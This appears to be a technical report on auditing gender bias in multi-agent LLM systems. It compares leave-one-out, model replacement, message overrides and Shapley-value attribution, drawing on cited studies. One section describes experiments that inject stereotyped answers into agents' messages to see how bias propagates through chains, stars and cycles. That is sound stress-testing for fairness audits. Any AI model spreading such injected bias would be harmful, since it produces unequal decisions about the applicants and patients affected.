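Suppose the gap between men and women is 0.12 if every agent sees names and 0.02 if none does, so hiding names from every agent would reduce it by 0.10. The auditor hides names from a random half of the agents. Those agents still read biased records from the other agents, so their gap falls only to 0.04. The agents that still see names now read some fairer records, so their gap falls to 0.09. The auditor therefore measures a difference of 0.05, which is half the effect of hiding names from every agent.

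To reduce interference, the auditor can randomly select clusters of agents that mostly deal with one another and hide names from everyone in those clusters. Agents who can see names then rarely meet agents who can't. Larger clusters have less contact with each other, but there are fewer of them, and the number of clusters now limits the evidence just as the number of runs did before.

Six clusters are too few for this test to ever meet the 5% standard. There are 20 ways to choose the three clusters where agents don't see names. Even if those three have the smallest gaps, a result at least that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance in 2 of the 20 choices, or 10%. With eight clusters, there are 70 choices, and the lowest possible chance of such a result is about 3%.

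Randomising in two stages also measures interference. The auditor first randomly assigns each cluster to have names hidden from either 20% or 80% of its agents, then randomly picks those agents within the cluster. Comparing agents who see names with agents in the same cluster who don't shows how an agent responds to not seeing them. Comparing agents who see names across the two kinds of cluster shows how much their colleagues' treatment affects them.

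If the population does not divide into clusters, the operator can change the rule for everyone in alternate weeks. This works badly when habits outlast their cause, as an opinion did in one experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. A hiring population might keep favouring men for weeks after the operator removes names from the files, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the names had no effect.

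An outside auditor can't assign any of these conditions on the open internet. The auditor can send matched applications from Jane and John to see how the population treats them now, but each application may enter the agents' memories and influence later decisions. The auditor should therefore send few test applications relative to ordinary traffic, and send them in random order.

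## What does removing or replacing an agent reveal?

Removing one agent from a biased population and rerunning the rest shows how much the bias depends on that agent. The result also depends on what takes the agent's place, so it is easy to misread. When agents duplicate one another, every agent can score zero even though the group is biased.

### The basic calculation

Leave-one-out is the change in the bias measure when the auditor removes one agent and keeps all the others:

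leave-one-out score of agent i = v(all) − v(all without i)

An agent's score is the bias with all agents present minus the bias with that agent removed, each averaged over runs. Suppose three hiring agents together have an approval rate 0.12 higher for men than for women, and the gap is 0.05 without the first agent. That agent's score is 0.07. A negative score means the gap is wider without the agent, so its presence reduces the bias.

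An auditor measuring how removing an agent changes a gap should record which group the gap favours as well as its size. If removing the agent turns a gap of 0.10 in favour of men into a gap of 0.10 in favour of women, the change is 0.20, but comparing only the sizes would give zero.

Each score is the difference between two averages, so it is noisier than either. If the gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.20, then 40 runs with the agent and 40 without it give a standard error of 0.20 × √(2/40) = 0.045. A score of 0.07 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 200 runs of each kind. A team of five therefore needs 1,200 runs, with 200 for the full team and 200 without each agent in turn.

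The auditor should remove the agent before the run starts, while all memories are empty, because a bias can outlast the agents that caused it.

### What takes the agent's place

"Removing an agent" can mean several things, and each answers a different question.

| What the auditor does | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|
| Deletes the agent | Whether the group is less biased without it |
| Keeps the role but runs it on another model | Whether the bias depends on the model in that role |
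| Rewrites the agent's prompt | Whether different instructions reduce the bias |
| Overrides a message the agent sends | How far that message sways the others |
| Asks a language model to predict the result without the agent | What that model expects, which may be wrong |

Even when deleting an agent, the auditor must decide how the system will run without it. If three agents decide by majority vote, deleting one leaves two, which can tie. If the auditor instead keeps the third seat but leaves it silent, the program might count the silence as a vote to reject.

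Deletion also changes what every later agent reads. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that extra runs can't correct for this. If an agent says something in 90% of cases and the next agent reads it in full, deleting the first agent changes what the second one reads at least 90% of the time. More runs give a more precise estimate of the effect of that change, but they don't remove the change. Chen and colleagues conclude that deletion measures the value of an agent's presence, which is separate from the value of what it said. Presence is the right thing to measure when an auditor is advising a company on whether to drop an agent, but not when the auditor wants to know whether the agent's messages were biased.

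Some groups can't run without a particular agent, and an auditor should record that agent's leave-one-out bias score as undefined. A common workaround is to give the group a score of zero when the agent is removed. This is reasonable for task success, since a group that can't run completes no tasks, but it is misleading for bias. A hiring team without its coordinator approves nobody, so the gap between men's and women's approval rates is zero. The coordinator's leave-one-out score then equals the team's entire bias, even if the coordinator treats everyone alike.

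*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) describes an alternative called retention, which works in every group. Retention keeps the agent in place and compares the message it sent with the average of what it would normally send. The method was designed for training agents, and it suits training better than auditing. If a screener recommends rejecting every woman, its message about any one woman is the same as what it would normally send, so its retention score is zero. Deleting the screener would reveal its effect, at least if no other agent does the same thing.

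### Testing the interventions against one another

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods most directly. It argues that a question about an agent's contribution is incomplete until it specifies the measure, the intervention, and how much weight each combination of the other agents gets. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the case where the other agents are unchanged, while the Shapley value spreads it over every possible combination.

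The tests used teams of four or five specialised agents running on GPT-5.4, some with an added orchestrator that assigned the work. The tasks were crafting items in a text version of Minecraft (the PlanCraft benchmark), office work, research questions and programming. The tests measured task success, so they show how the methods behave but do not show which agents cause bias.

An agent's measured effect depended heavily on whether it was deleted or modified. Averaged over combinations of teammates, deleting the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, while running it on a different model changed the rate by −4 to +3 points in most cases. The teams needed an agent in that role, but it hardly mattered which of the two models filled it. In the programming task, only one agent could edit the code. Deleting it lowered the success rate by more than 60 points in two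 of the four team layouts, while giving it a better prompt raised the rate by only 2 or 3.

Results also depend on the substitute model. Lu and colleagues repeated the replacement test on PlanCraft with five different models. The smallest, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, did almost nothing useful, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent. The other substitutes produced different rankings of the agents, mainly near the bottom. In a discrimination audit, a substitute could also introduce its own bias. The auditor should therefore test each substitute alone first, with swapped labels, and try more than one.

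Instead of running the team without an agent, an auditor can have a model predict the result, which is much cheaper. Running every combination of agents on PlanCraft cost about $705, while predicting the results with a small model cost about $27. But the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed. GPT-5.4 was no more reliable than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and prompting the model to check or revise its answers didn't consistently help.

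The predictions were sometimes better at ranking combinations than at estimating their success. Lu and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. Repeating the real PlanCraft runs gave correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86, so that is about the best a prediction could do. GPT-5-mini reached 0.72 in teams of equals that shared their findings. In teams with both an orchestrator and direct contact between workers, it scored −0.08, so its ranking was useless. An auditor can't tell which case applies without running the real teams. Imagined removal might help an auditor choose which agents to test first, but it can't support a finding.

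Leave-one-out did much better as a shortcut. Its ranking of the agents had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.82 with the Shapley ranking, depending on the intervention, and it used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The saving grows quickly with team size. Leave-one-out needs one set of runs for the full team and one for each missing agent, so 6 sets for five agents and 21 for twenty. Testing every combination of agents takes 32 sets for five agents and more than a million for twenty.

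Part of this agreement arises because any method will rank an agent first if the team can't work without it, as can be true of an orchestrator or a programmer. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation among the others fell by 0.11 on average. This drop matters for auditing bias because the bias may not depend on any single agent.

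### An audit of a medical team

Lu and colleagues also audited MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which one agent assigns each case to specialists, the specialists discuss it, and other agents summarise the discussion and review the result. All the agents ran on GPT-5-mini. The researchers then replaced the model in one role at a time with Qwen 3.5 and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions.

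The two measures ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. Replacing the specialists' model raised the ethics score by 6 points, the largest gain of any role, and modestly lowered diagnostic accuracy. The safety reviewer was an exception. Replacing its model lowered both scores, ethics by 8 points and accuracy by 1, so GPT-5-mini was the better choice for that role. An auditor therefore can't assume that the agents that matter most for performance also matter most for bias, and has to score them on the bias measure itself.

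Lu and colleagues then replaced the model in three roles at once: the specialists, the agent that assigns cases, and the reviewer that records the doctors' reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points and diagnostic accuracy held steady. Deleting three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An auditor who tried only deletion would have concluded that the team was better left alone and missed a change that seems to help.

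Both changes are small. With 200 ethics questions, a 4-point difference is about eight answers, so chance may account for some of it. The ethics questions also test what the team knows about medical ethics, and a team could answer them well while treating men and women differently.

### When agents can stand in for one another

Leave-one-out fails when the remaining agents can produce the bias without the missing one. Suppose a team of three has a bias of 0.3 whenever at least two members are present, perhaps because it takes two agents to reinforce a stereotype.

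| Agents present | Bias |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.3 |
| Any one alone | 0 |

Removing A leaves B and C, whose bias is still 0.3, so A's score is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. B and C also score 0 by the same calculation. An auditor who reads the scores one at a time would clear every agent, even though the team's bias is 0.3.

Something similar happened in the office tasks that Lu and colleagues used. Two of the five agents had the same job, handling customer records and email, so deleting either one made little difference. The correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley rankings was only 0.10 to 0.50 in teams without an orchestrator. It was 0.90 when an orchestrator directed separate workers, because both methods ranked at least the orchestrator similarly.

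Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, made every agent redundant by cloning it. The original team had three agents that separately answered parts of a medical question. The researchers compared leave-one-out with exact Shapley values on 50 cases, using another measure of rank agreement on which 1 again means the same order.

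| | Rank agreement with Shapley | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Three different agents | 0.575 | 15.08 |
| Each agent with an identical clone | 0.000 | 21.18 |

A repeat with four agents gave the same pattern, with agreement falling from 0.443 to zero. This was largely to be expected, because if every agent has a perfect clone, removing one loses nothing, so every score must be zero and there is no order left to compare. Jiang and colleagues give a simple case in which three agents all submit the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each leave-one-out score is zero, although the Shapley value gives each agent a third of the points.

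The first row of the table is arguably more worrying, because leave-one-out did poorly even though those agents had no clones. In one case, the three agents had Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0, so leave-one-out did not detect the first agent's contribution.

Adding up the scores is a quick way to check whether the agents' effects depend on one another. If each agent contributed a fixed amount regardless of which others were present, the scores would sum to the group's bias. In the team of three, they sum to zero while the bias is 0.3, which suggests that the agents can stand in for one another. A sum well above the group's bias suggests that several agents have to be present together. The check can miss these dependencies if a team has both kinds and they cancel out.

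The auditor can then remove agents in pairs. Without A and B, only C is left and the bias disappears, so the pair has a score of 0.3. This takes 10 extra sets of runs for five agents and 190 for twenty. If the auditor knows which agents share a role, removing those together first takes fewer runs.

Removing pairs detects the dependence but doesn't measure how much of the bias belongs to A. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact, no fixed score for each agent can add up correctly for every subset. In the team of three, for example, each agent alone has no bias, so each score would have to be zero, but any two together have a bias of 0.3.

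### When deleting an agent makes the group too small

Deleting an agent also makes the group smaller, which can change the bias no matter which agent is removed. In the simulated Llama populations whose preference reversed from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more, deleting any one agent from a group of six before the run would prevent the reversal, so each of the six would seem wholly responsible for it.

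That is an inference from the threshold that Flint and colleagues published. They didn't test removing agents.

An auditor who records only which word wins more often will see the answer flip every time an agent is removed, even though the underlying change could be much smaller. If "gay" won 48% of runs in groups of five and 52% in groups of six (invented figures), each agent's score would be 4 percentage points. Each score measures the same effect of having one agent fewer, so adding up the six scores counts that effect six times and gives 24 points, although the group of six is only 2 points away from an even split.

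Replacing an agent keeps the group at six, which solves this problem but creates another, because all the agents in these simulations are copies of one model. Replacing one with a fresh copy changes nothing, so every score is zero. If the auditor deletes agents instead, every copy has the same true score, as long as they all have the same chances of meeting one another. Any differences between the measured scores are then noise. With 24 copies and the usual 5% standard, about one would look unusual by chance alone, and a careless auditor might blame it for the bias.

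Removing agents from a population of identical copies can't show that a particular one is responsible for the bias, because they all follow the same policy. The auditor can learn more by replacing the model behind every agent at once. If the bias disappears or changes direction, it depended on how the first model responds. The auditor could also replace a quarter of the agents, then half, to see how many replacements it takes to change the bias.

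### Overriding what an agent says

Identical agents can have different effects if they occupy different positions. An auditor can measure this by overriding one agent's message while leaving everything else unchanged, then watching what the others do.

*Corrupting Ties* reports an experiment of this kind with five identical agents in five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Whose answers each agent sees | Who decides |
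|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All four others | Majority vote |
| Mesh | Three others | Majority vote |
| Star | The centre sees everyone, and the rest see only the centre | The central agent |
| Chain | The agent before it | The last agent |
| Cycle | The agent before it, with the last reporting back to the first | The first agent |

The agents made yes-or-no predictions about income, reoffending and readmission to hospital. Each of the three datasets had 1,000 people, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of true and false cases. The experimenters replaced chosen answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and added a crude justification, such as the claim that women are known not to earn that much. They never changed the final decision, and agents that answered again in a later round answered normally.

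Overriding a single agent raised the equal opportunity difference by up to 0.70 in a chain and up to 0.61 in a cycle. In a fully connected group, the largest rise was 0.25, which required overriding four of the five agents. The rises in the mesh were even smaller. Each agent in a chain sees only one other agent's answer, so there are no others to offset a biased one. In a fully connected group, agents see the biased answer alongside others, and the final vote can stay the same even if some agents change their answers.

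The largest effects all came from one small model, Qwen3-8B. Letting it reason at length before answering reduced them, and two of the other four models were fairly stable in most arrangements. The 0.70 figure is therefore closer to a worst case than a typical result.

In the star, an agent's position mattered more than the number of agents overridden. With Qwen3-8B, overriding the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's final decisions. Overriding one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing, while overriding all four changed about 13.5% of the final decisions. Deleting the central agent couldn't have shown this, because no agent would have been left to make the final decision.

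In chains, overriding an agent generally had more effect the closer that agent was to the end. For one Gemma model, 17% of later decisions changed when the experimenters overrode the first agent, and 30% changed when they overrode the fourth. In the cycle with Qwen3-8B, however, overriding the fifth agent, which reports directly to the decision-maker, changed about 14% of final decisions, while overriding the fourth changed 28%. *Corrupting Ties* suggests one possible explanation, which is that the decision-maker can recognise a blatant stereotype but has more trouble with one that another agent has already paraphrased. If so, passing a biased judgement through an intermediary makes it more persuasive.

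### Changes that the fairness measure misses

A fairness measure can stay nearly the same while many decisions change. In one chain of Gemma agents, overriding the fourth agent flipped up to 20% of final decisions but barely changed the equal opportunity difference.

Each dataset has 250 women for whom the right answer is "true". If an override makes the group wrong about 30 of them and right about 30 others, 60 decisions change but the rate for women stays the same. The measure also ignores the half of the sample whose right answer is "false". Because the formula subtracts the lower rate from the higher one, it doesn't show which rate is higher.

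An auditor should therefore also count how many decisions changed. That count needs a baseline, since the same group can answer differently from one run to the next without any override. For one model in *Corrupting Ties*, 16% to 39% of decisions in chains and cycles differed between two ordinary runs, depending on the dataset. Only changes beyond that level can be due to the override.

The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If 12% of decisions move towards the overriding answer and 4% move away from it, 16% have changed, but the net movement towards the bias is only 8%. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B followed the bias. The Gemma agents in the chain where 20% of decisions flipped did not move consistently either way, and a larger Gemma model tended to move away from the bias in chains and cycles. When the experimenters gave Qwen3-8B random answers instead of biased ones,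 many of its decisions still changed, but with little movement towards the stereotype. An audit needs a control like this to show that the other agents are responding to the bias and not just to an unexpected message.

The agents' stated reasons were a poor guide to why their predictions changed. The experimenters read Qwen3-8B's justifications for income predictions that were correct before the override and then flipped in its direction. The agents now dismissed evidence about women, such as education or investment gains, that had previously been enough, and accepted evidence about men that they had previously found too weak. Some agents explicitly rejected judging people by gender but still reversed their decision.

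### Using an override to find an existing bias

Injecting a stereotype shows where a group of agents is vulnerable, but not that any agent is causing a bias now, because the experimenter supplied the bias. A central agent that treats everyone fairly would still appear influential in this test.

An auditor can look for an existing bias by replacing an agent's message with a fairer version. Suppose a screening agent writes a note about Jane's application. The auditor gives the same agent the same application under the name John, changes the name and pronouns in the new note to Jane's, and puts it in place of the original. The later agents then run again. If this raises women's approval rate by 0.08 on average, the screener's response to the name lowers the rate by that much in this group of agents.

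Chen and colleagues developed the replay that this requires. They keep everything before the chosen message, replace the message, and run only what comes after it. This avoids the problem with deletion, because the later agents always read a message that the agent could really have sent. The method can also work with few repetitions. In a team where one agent planned and another solved the problem, four reruns per message ranked the alternatives almost as consistently as sixteen did. The correlation with a sixteen-run reference was 0.69, and the correlation between two such references was only 0.73. The method is exact only if the auditor can restore everything that influences the later agents, including their memories and the results of any searches they made.

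## How can the effect be divided among the agents?

An auditor can divide a group's bias among its agents with the Shapley value, which is an agent's average effect over all the orders in which the agents could join the group. These shares always add up to the group's bias, while leave-one-out scores often don't. But if the agents are identical copies, their shares are equal, and the auditor learns nothing about what to fix. The auditor can then learn more by dividing the bias among the system's settings, such as its model, prompt and memory length.

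### Averaging over every order

Suppose three hiring agents, A, B and C, have no bias when any one of them works alone. Any two together have a bias of 0.1, and all three have a bias of 0.3. If the agents join one at a time, the amount each one adds depends on its place in the order:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
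| B, A, C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three Shapley values add up to 0.3. Each leave-one-out score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so those scores add up to 0.6, twice the actual bias. Leave-one-out treats every agent as the last to join, which is when an agent adds the most in this team.

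The general formula for agent i in a group of n is:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a coalition without agent i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is its bias when it runs without the rest. The sum covers every such coalition, including the empty one. The exclamation marks are factorials, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For A, that share is 1/3 for nobody, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for both:

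(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0.1) + (1/6 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.1

Every group size has the same total weight. In a team of six, only a sixth of the weight is on the comparison between the full team and the other five agents. The rest is on comparisons between smaller groups, which the company may never use. This is awkward because a bias can change direction as a group grows, as it did in the Llama populations that Flint and colleagues simulated.

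### The four axioms

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to share a payoff among people who cooperate. It is the only division that satisfies four rules, or axioms. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* that it satisfies all four.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the group's bias, minus any bias that exists without the agents |
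| Symmetry | Two agents that have the same effect on every coalition get the same share |
| Nullity | An agent that never changes the bias gets zero |
| Linearity | If the bias measure is the sum of two other measures, an agent's share is the sum of its shares of those two |

Linearity is useful when the bias is a gap between two rates. The auditor can divide men's approval rate among the agents, do the same for women's, and subtract one set of shares from the other. This works only if the auditor records the gap with its sign.

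Efficiency requires a starting point. If a fixed rule would decide the applications without the agents, the agents' shares add up to only the difference between their gap and that rule's gap.

The axioms describe a fair way to share a payoff, which may not be a fair way to share blame. An agent's share of an average bias also doesn't determine who is responsible for rejecting a particular applicant.

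### Identical agents, equal shares

In the naming game, populations of 24 copies of Llama 3 chose M over Q in all 40 runs. If the bias measure is M's share of wins minus Q's, it equals 1. The agents are identical and meet at random, so an auditor could tell by symmetry, before running the game, that their Shapley values would be equal. Each agent's value is therefore 1/24.

The answer is correct, since every copy contributes equally, but it gives the auditor no reason to replace one agent rather than another.

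Teams with the same Shapley values can also respond differently when an agent is removed. In the redundant team, the bias was 0.3 whenever at least two of the three members were present, so the second agent to join adds 0.3 and the others add nothing. Each agent is second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.1, as in the team above. Yet removing one agent lowers the bias by 0.2 in that team but has no effect in the redundant one. An auditor should therefore report leave-one-out scores alongside Shapley values.

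### Scoring pairs of agents

An interaction index measures how much more bias agents produce together than expected from their separate effects. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives such an index from axioms like Shapley's. The index extends the Shapley value from single agents to pairs and larger coalitions.

For A and B, the calculation starts from this quantity:

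v(S with A and B) − v(S with A) − v(S with B) + v(S)

The index is a weighted average of it over all coalitions S of the other agents, as *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) explains. In the first team, the only other agent is C, so there are two cases:

- Without C: 0.1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.1
- With C: 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.1

The two cases have equal weight, so the index is 0.1 for every pair, including A and B. A positive index means the two agents reinforce each other's effect.

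A more intuitive rule, described in *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), gives the same number. The interaction between A and B is A's value when B is present minus A's value when B is absent. With B already there, A adds 0.1 if it joins before C and 0.2 if it joins after, for an average of 0.15. Without B, A adds 0 or 0.1, for an average of 0.05. The difference is 0.1.

The index can mislead in the redundant team, where the quantity for A and B is 0.3 without C and 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = −0.3 with C. The average is zero, so the agents appear not to interact.

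To avoid this, the auditor can calculate a joint term for each coalition, which is its bias minus the joint terms of all the smaller coalitions inside it. Jiang and colleagues use such terms to compute Shapley values, splitting each one equally among its members. The joint terms clearly separate the two teams:

| | First team | Redundant team |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each agent | 0.1 | 0.1 |
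| Leave-one-out score of each agent | 0.2 | 0 |
| Interaction index of each pair | 0.1 | 0 |
| Joint term of each pair | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Joint term of all three | 0 | −0.6 |

In the redundant team, A gets half of 0.3 from its pair with B, half of 0.3 from its pair with C, and a third of −0.6 from the trio. That comes to 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 0.1.

Interaction scores don't generally add up to the group's bias. *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that the index doesn't satisfy efficiency. In the first team, the agents' values and the pairs' scores total 0.6. Other indices do add up, such as the Shapley Taylor index, which gives each agent in the first team 0 and each pair 0.1. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) compares several of these indices and shows how to estimate them by sampling.

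Scores for pairs are also noisier than scores for single agents, because each comparison combines four averages instead of two. Getting the same precision takes twice as many runs of each coalition. In a randomly paired population of copies, every pair has the same score. An auditor can learn from that score that the bias arises when agents work together, but still won't know what to change.

### Dividing the bias among settings

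The players in the Shapley formula can be settings of the whole system, such as the pairing rule, memory length, prompt and model, rather than agents. A setting is "present" when it has its current value and "absent" when it has a reference value that the auditor chooses.

Suppose a company runs 24 copies of a hiring agent, and the auditor tests another model and an empty memory:

| Model | Memory | Gap in approval rates |
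|---|---|---|
| Reference | Empty | 0.02 |
| Current | Empty | 0.04 |
| Reference | Current | 0.02 |
| Current | Current | 0.12 |

Switching to the current model adds 0.02 to the gap if the memory is empty and 0.10 if it is not, so the model's Shapley value is the average, 0.06. The current memory adds 0 with the reference model and 0.08 with the current one, so its value is 0.04. The two values sum to 0.10, the amount by which the current gap exceeds the reference gap.

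The interaction between the model and the memory is 0.12 − 0.04 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.08. Most of the bias therefore depends on having both, so the company could remove most of it by either replacing the model, which would cut the gap to 0.02, or emptying the memory, which would cut it to 0.04. The company could not have learned this by dividing the bias among 24 identical agents.

Including the prompt and the pairing rule gives 16 combinations to run, however many agents there are. But the shares depend on the reference values, just as the effect of replacing an agent depends on the substitute.

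Simulations outside hiring suggest that all these settings can matter. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.2 agents played a game in which each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Rewriting the same character description in a more elaborate style cut cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%. Against four simple programmed opponents, the same rewrite changed cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Interaction between agents also enlarged the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it for DeepSeek V3.2.

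Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. In all four models tested, how often agents were active affected how much like-minded agents interacted. Memory length affected this in three of the models, and the number of recommended posts had little effect.

The model may matter more than any one agent, even a prominent one. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulated social networks with random combinations of seven settings. The choice of model had the largest effect on how opinions changed, while a deliberately biased news agent in the best-connected position had no measurable effect. But the model explained only about 9% of the variation in how far agents moved towards or away from agreement.

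*More Is Not Always Better* shows what a full calculation looks like. In it, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that a developer can add to an agent. These are the Shapley values for a small Llama model, where a positive value means that the component improved the agent's score:

| Component | Factual questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
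| Reflection on its own work | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These shares differ enough that a developer would keep tool use and probably drop planning. But a component's share also depends on the task, since reflection was nearly worthless for factual questions and useful for maths. An auditor would therefore have to recalculate the shares for the bias measure.

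Interactions were much harder to estimate precisely. Liu estimated a joint term of 0.175 for tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. This is almost as large as the whole value of tool use, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.352. A statistical model that gave each component one fixed effect also predicted omitted combinations better than a model with added terms for pairs, because 32 combinations provided too little data to estimate the extra terms well.

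*Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) describes a related method that divides the variance of a simulation's output among its inputs. The method shows which inputs make the output vary most, but not whether they raise or lower it. For an auditor who wants to reduce a particular gap, dividing the gap itself is more direct.

### Sampling orders to save runs

An exact calculation needs the bias of all 2ⁿ coalitions. For 24 agents, that is nearly 17 million, and each coalition needs many runs.

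The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of the agents. For each order, the auditor adds the agents one at a time and records how the bias changes at each step. The auditor then averages each agent's changes across all the sampled orders. For 24 agents, 100 orders take 2,400 measurements.

Sampling can take surprisingly few runs when the results are noisy. Suppose again that the gap varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the auditor makes one run at each step. Averaging over 200 orders then gives each agent's value a standard error of about 0.02. For five agents, that takes 1,000 runs, compared with 1,200 for leave-one-out. Sampling needs fewer because each run gives the bias both after one agent joins and before the next one does. Agents' effects also differ from order to order, which adds some error, but this would be very small in the three-agent example.

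Tang and colleagues used sampling to score individual actions. They simulated economies, financial markets and social networks, and looked for extreme events such as a sudden jump in market volatility. Their calculation treated each agent's action at each time step as a player, rather than each agent. An agent's total is the sum of its actions' scores, and adding up the scores within a time step shows when the risk built up.

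A check of the sampling used 4 agents and 5 time steps, which gives 20 actions and about a million coalitions. With 1,000 sampled orders, the similarity between the estimates and the exact values was above 0.99, on a scale where 1 means the scores are in the same proportions. This took about 20,000 measurements, or 2% of the number needed for the exact calculation. Ten orders were sometimes far too few, with an average similarity as low as 0.66 for one model in the market simulation.

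The scores often identified actions that mattered. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, replacing the three highest-scoring actions lowered the final risk by 36%, while replacing three random ones raised it by 3.5%. But with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three highest-scoring actions raised the risk by 32%. Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their concentration index is 0 when all agents contribute equally and close to 1 when one agent contributes everything. It averaged between 0.33 and 0.61, so the contributions were uneven but not always confined to a few agents.

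They removed an action by replacing it with a safe one, such as holding shares instead of trading, and replaying all the other actions exactly as they had happened. This would be a problem in an audit of collective bias. If one agent's sale led another to sell, the second sale still takes place after the first is removed. The calculation therefore includes the effect of the sales on the market but leaves out the effect of one agent on another's decision, which the audit most needs to capture.

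Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by having a language model read the transcript of one run and trace which agents supplied the content behind each scored part of the answer. On the same 50 medical cases they used to test leave-one-out, this method used 85.7% fewer model calls than the exact calculation, and its rankings had an agreement of 0.814 with the exact ones. But the agents in those cases worked separately, so none influenced another. The method also assigns credit for the content of one answer, while a gap between men and women appears only across many decisions.

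### A million accounts at once

Even sampling becomes impractical for very large populations. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) instead uses a method that Shapley developed with Robert Aumann. It raises every agent's activity together, from a baseline to its observed level, and adds up how strongly the group measure responds to each agent along the way:

φ_i = (z_i − z⁰) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂z_i (z⁰ + τ(z − z⁰)) dτ

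Here z_i is a feature of agent i, such as its number of posts, z⁰ is the baseline, and f is the group measure. As τ goes from 0 to 1, all the agents' features move from the baseline to their observed levels. The derivative ∂f/∂z_i is the rate at which f changes when only agent i's feature changes. If agents have several features, the formula applies to each one and the results are summed.

The study applied this to 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. One measure was the "heat" of a topic, which combines the average user's followers, posts on the topic and replies received, all on logarithmic scales. For a technology topic called Mythos, the study compared the full population with panels of 100 users:

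| Users included | Share of the top tenth by followers | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,671,587 | 24% | 76% |
| 100 from the most visible 5% | 48% | 52% |
| 100 at random | 10% | 90% |

Studying only visible accounts would therefore double the apparent importance of the top tenth, while a random panel would understate it. According to the study, much of the difference comes from which users are in the panel.

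*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* proves that a researcher can correct the panel's figures if the group measure is an average of something calculated separately for each agent. Multiplying every panel member's share by the same number then gives that member's share in the full population. This is not guaranteed for other measures.

In an example from the proof, three agents have activity levels of 1, 1 and 2. The group measure is the sum of the products for every pair, plus a constant that doesn't affect the shares. The products are 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. The method splits each product equally between the two agents involved, so the first two agents get 30% each and the third gets 40%. In a panel with only the first and third agents, each gets 50%. Moving from that panel to the full group multiplies the first agent's share by 0.6 and the third's by 0.8, so no single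 factor converts the panel's shares into the group's.

The correction would work for a simple hiring audit. If every agent handles the same number of men and women, the population's gap is the average of the agents' own gaps. But the shares would then show only which agents made the unequal decisions, not which influenced those decisions. For measures that depend on how agents compare with one another, such as the variance of their opinions, panel shares can be badly wrong. Rankings were much more reliable than shares in the Bluesky data, where panel members kept almost the same order as in the full population.

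The method takes about 9 milliseconds for a million users, compared with about 15 minutes for sampling, because it applies a formula to recorded data and never reruns the population. It therefore can't show what would have happened without a particular user. The study explicitly disclaims counterfactual causation and says that an agent "drove" an outcome only in the sense of having a large share of the attribution.

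There are other obstacles to using it on AI agents. The Bluesky users are people, and the study tested it on simulations with at most 1,000 language-model agents. The measure must also be a smooth function of the agents' features, so an auditor would have to replace a majority vote, which can jump when one vote changes, with a smooth approximation. The ranking also depends on the baseline. In a test with 10,000 users, changing the baseline from zero to users' first-day activity left the top ten nearly unchanged, but the full rankings under the two baselines were almost unrelated.

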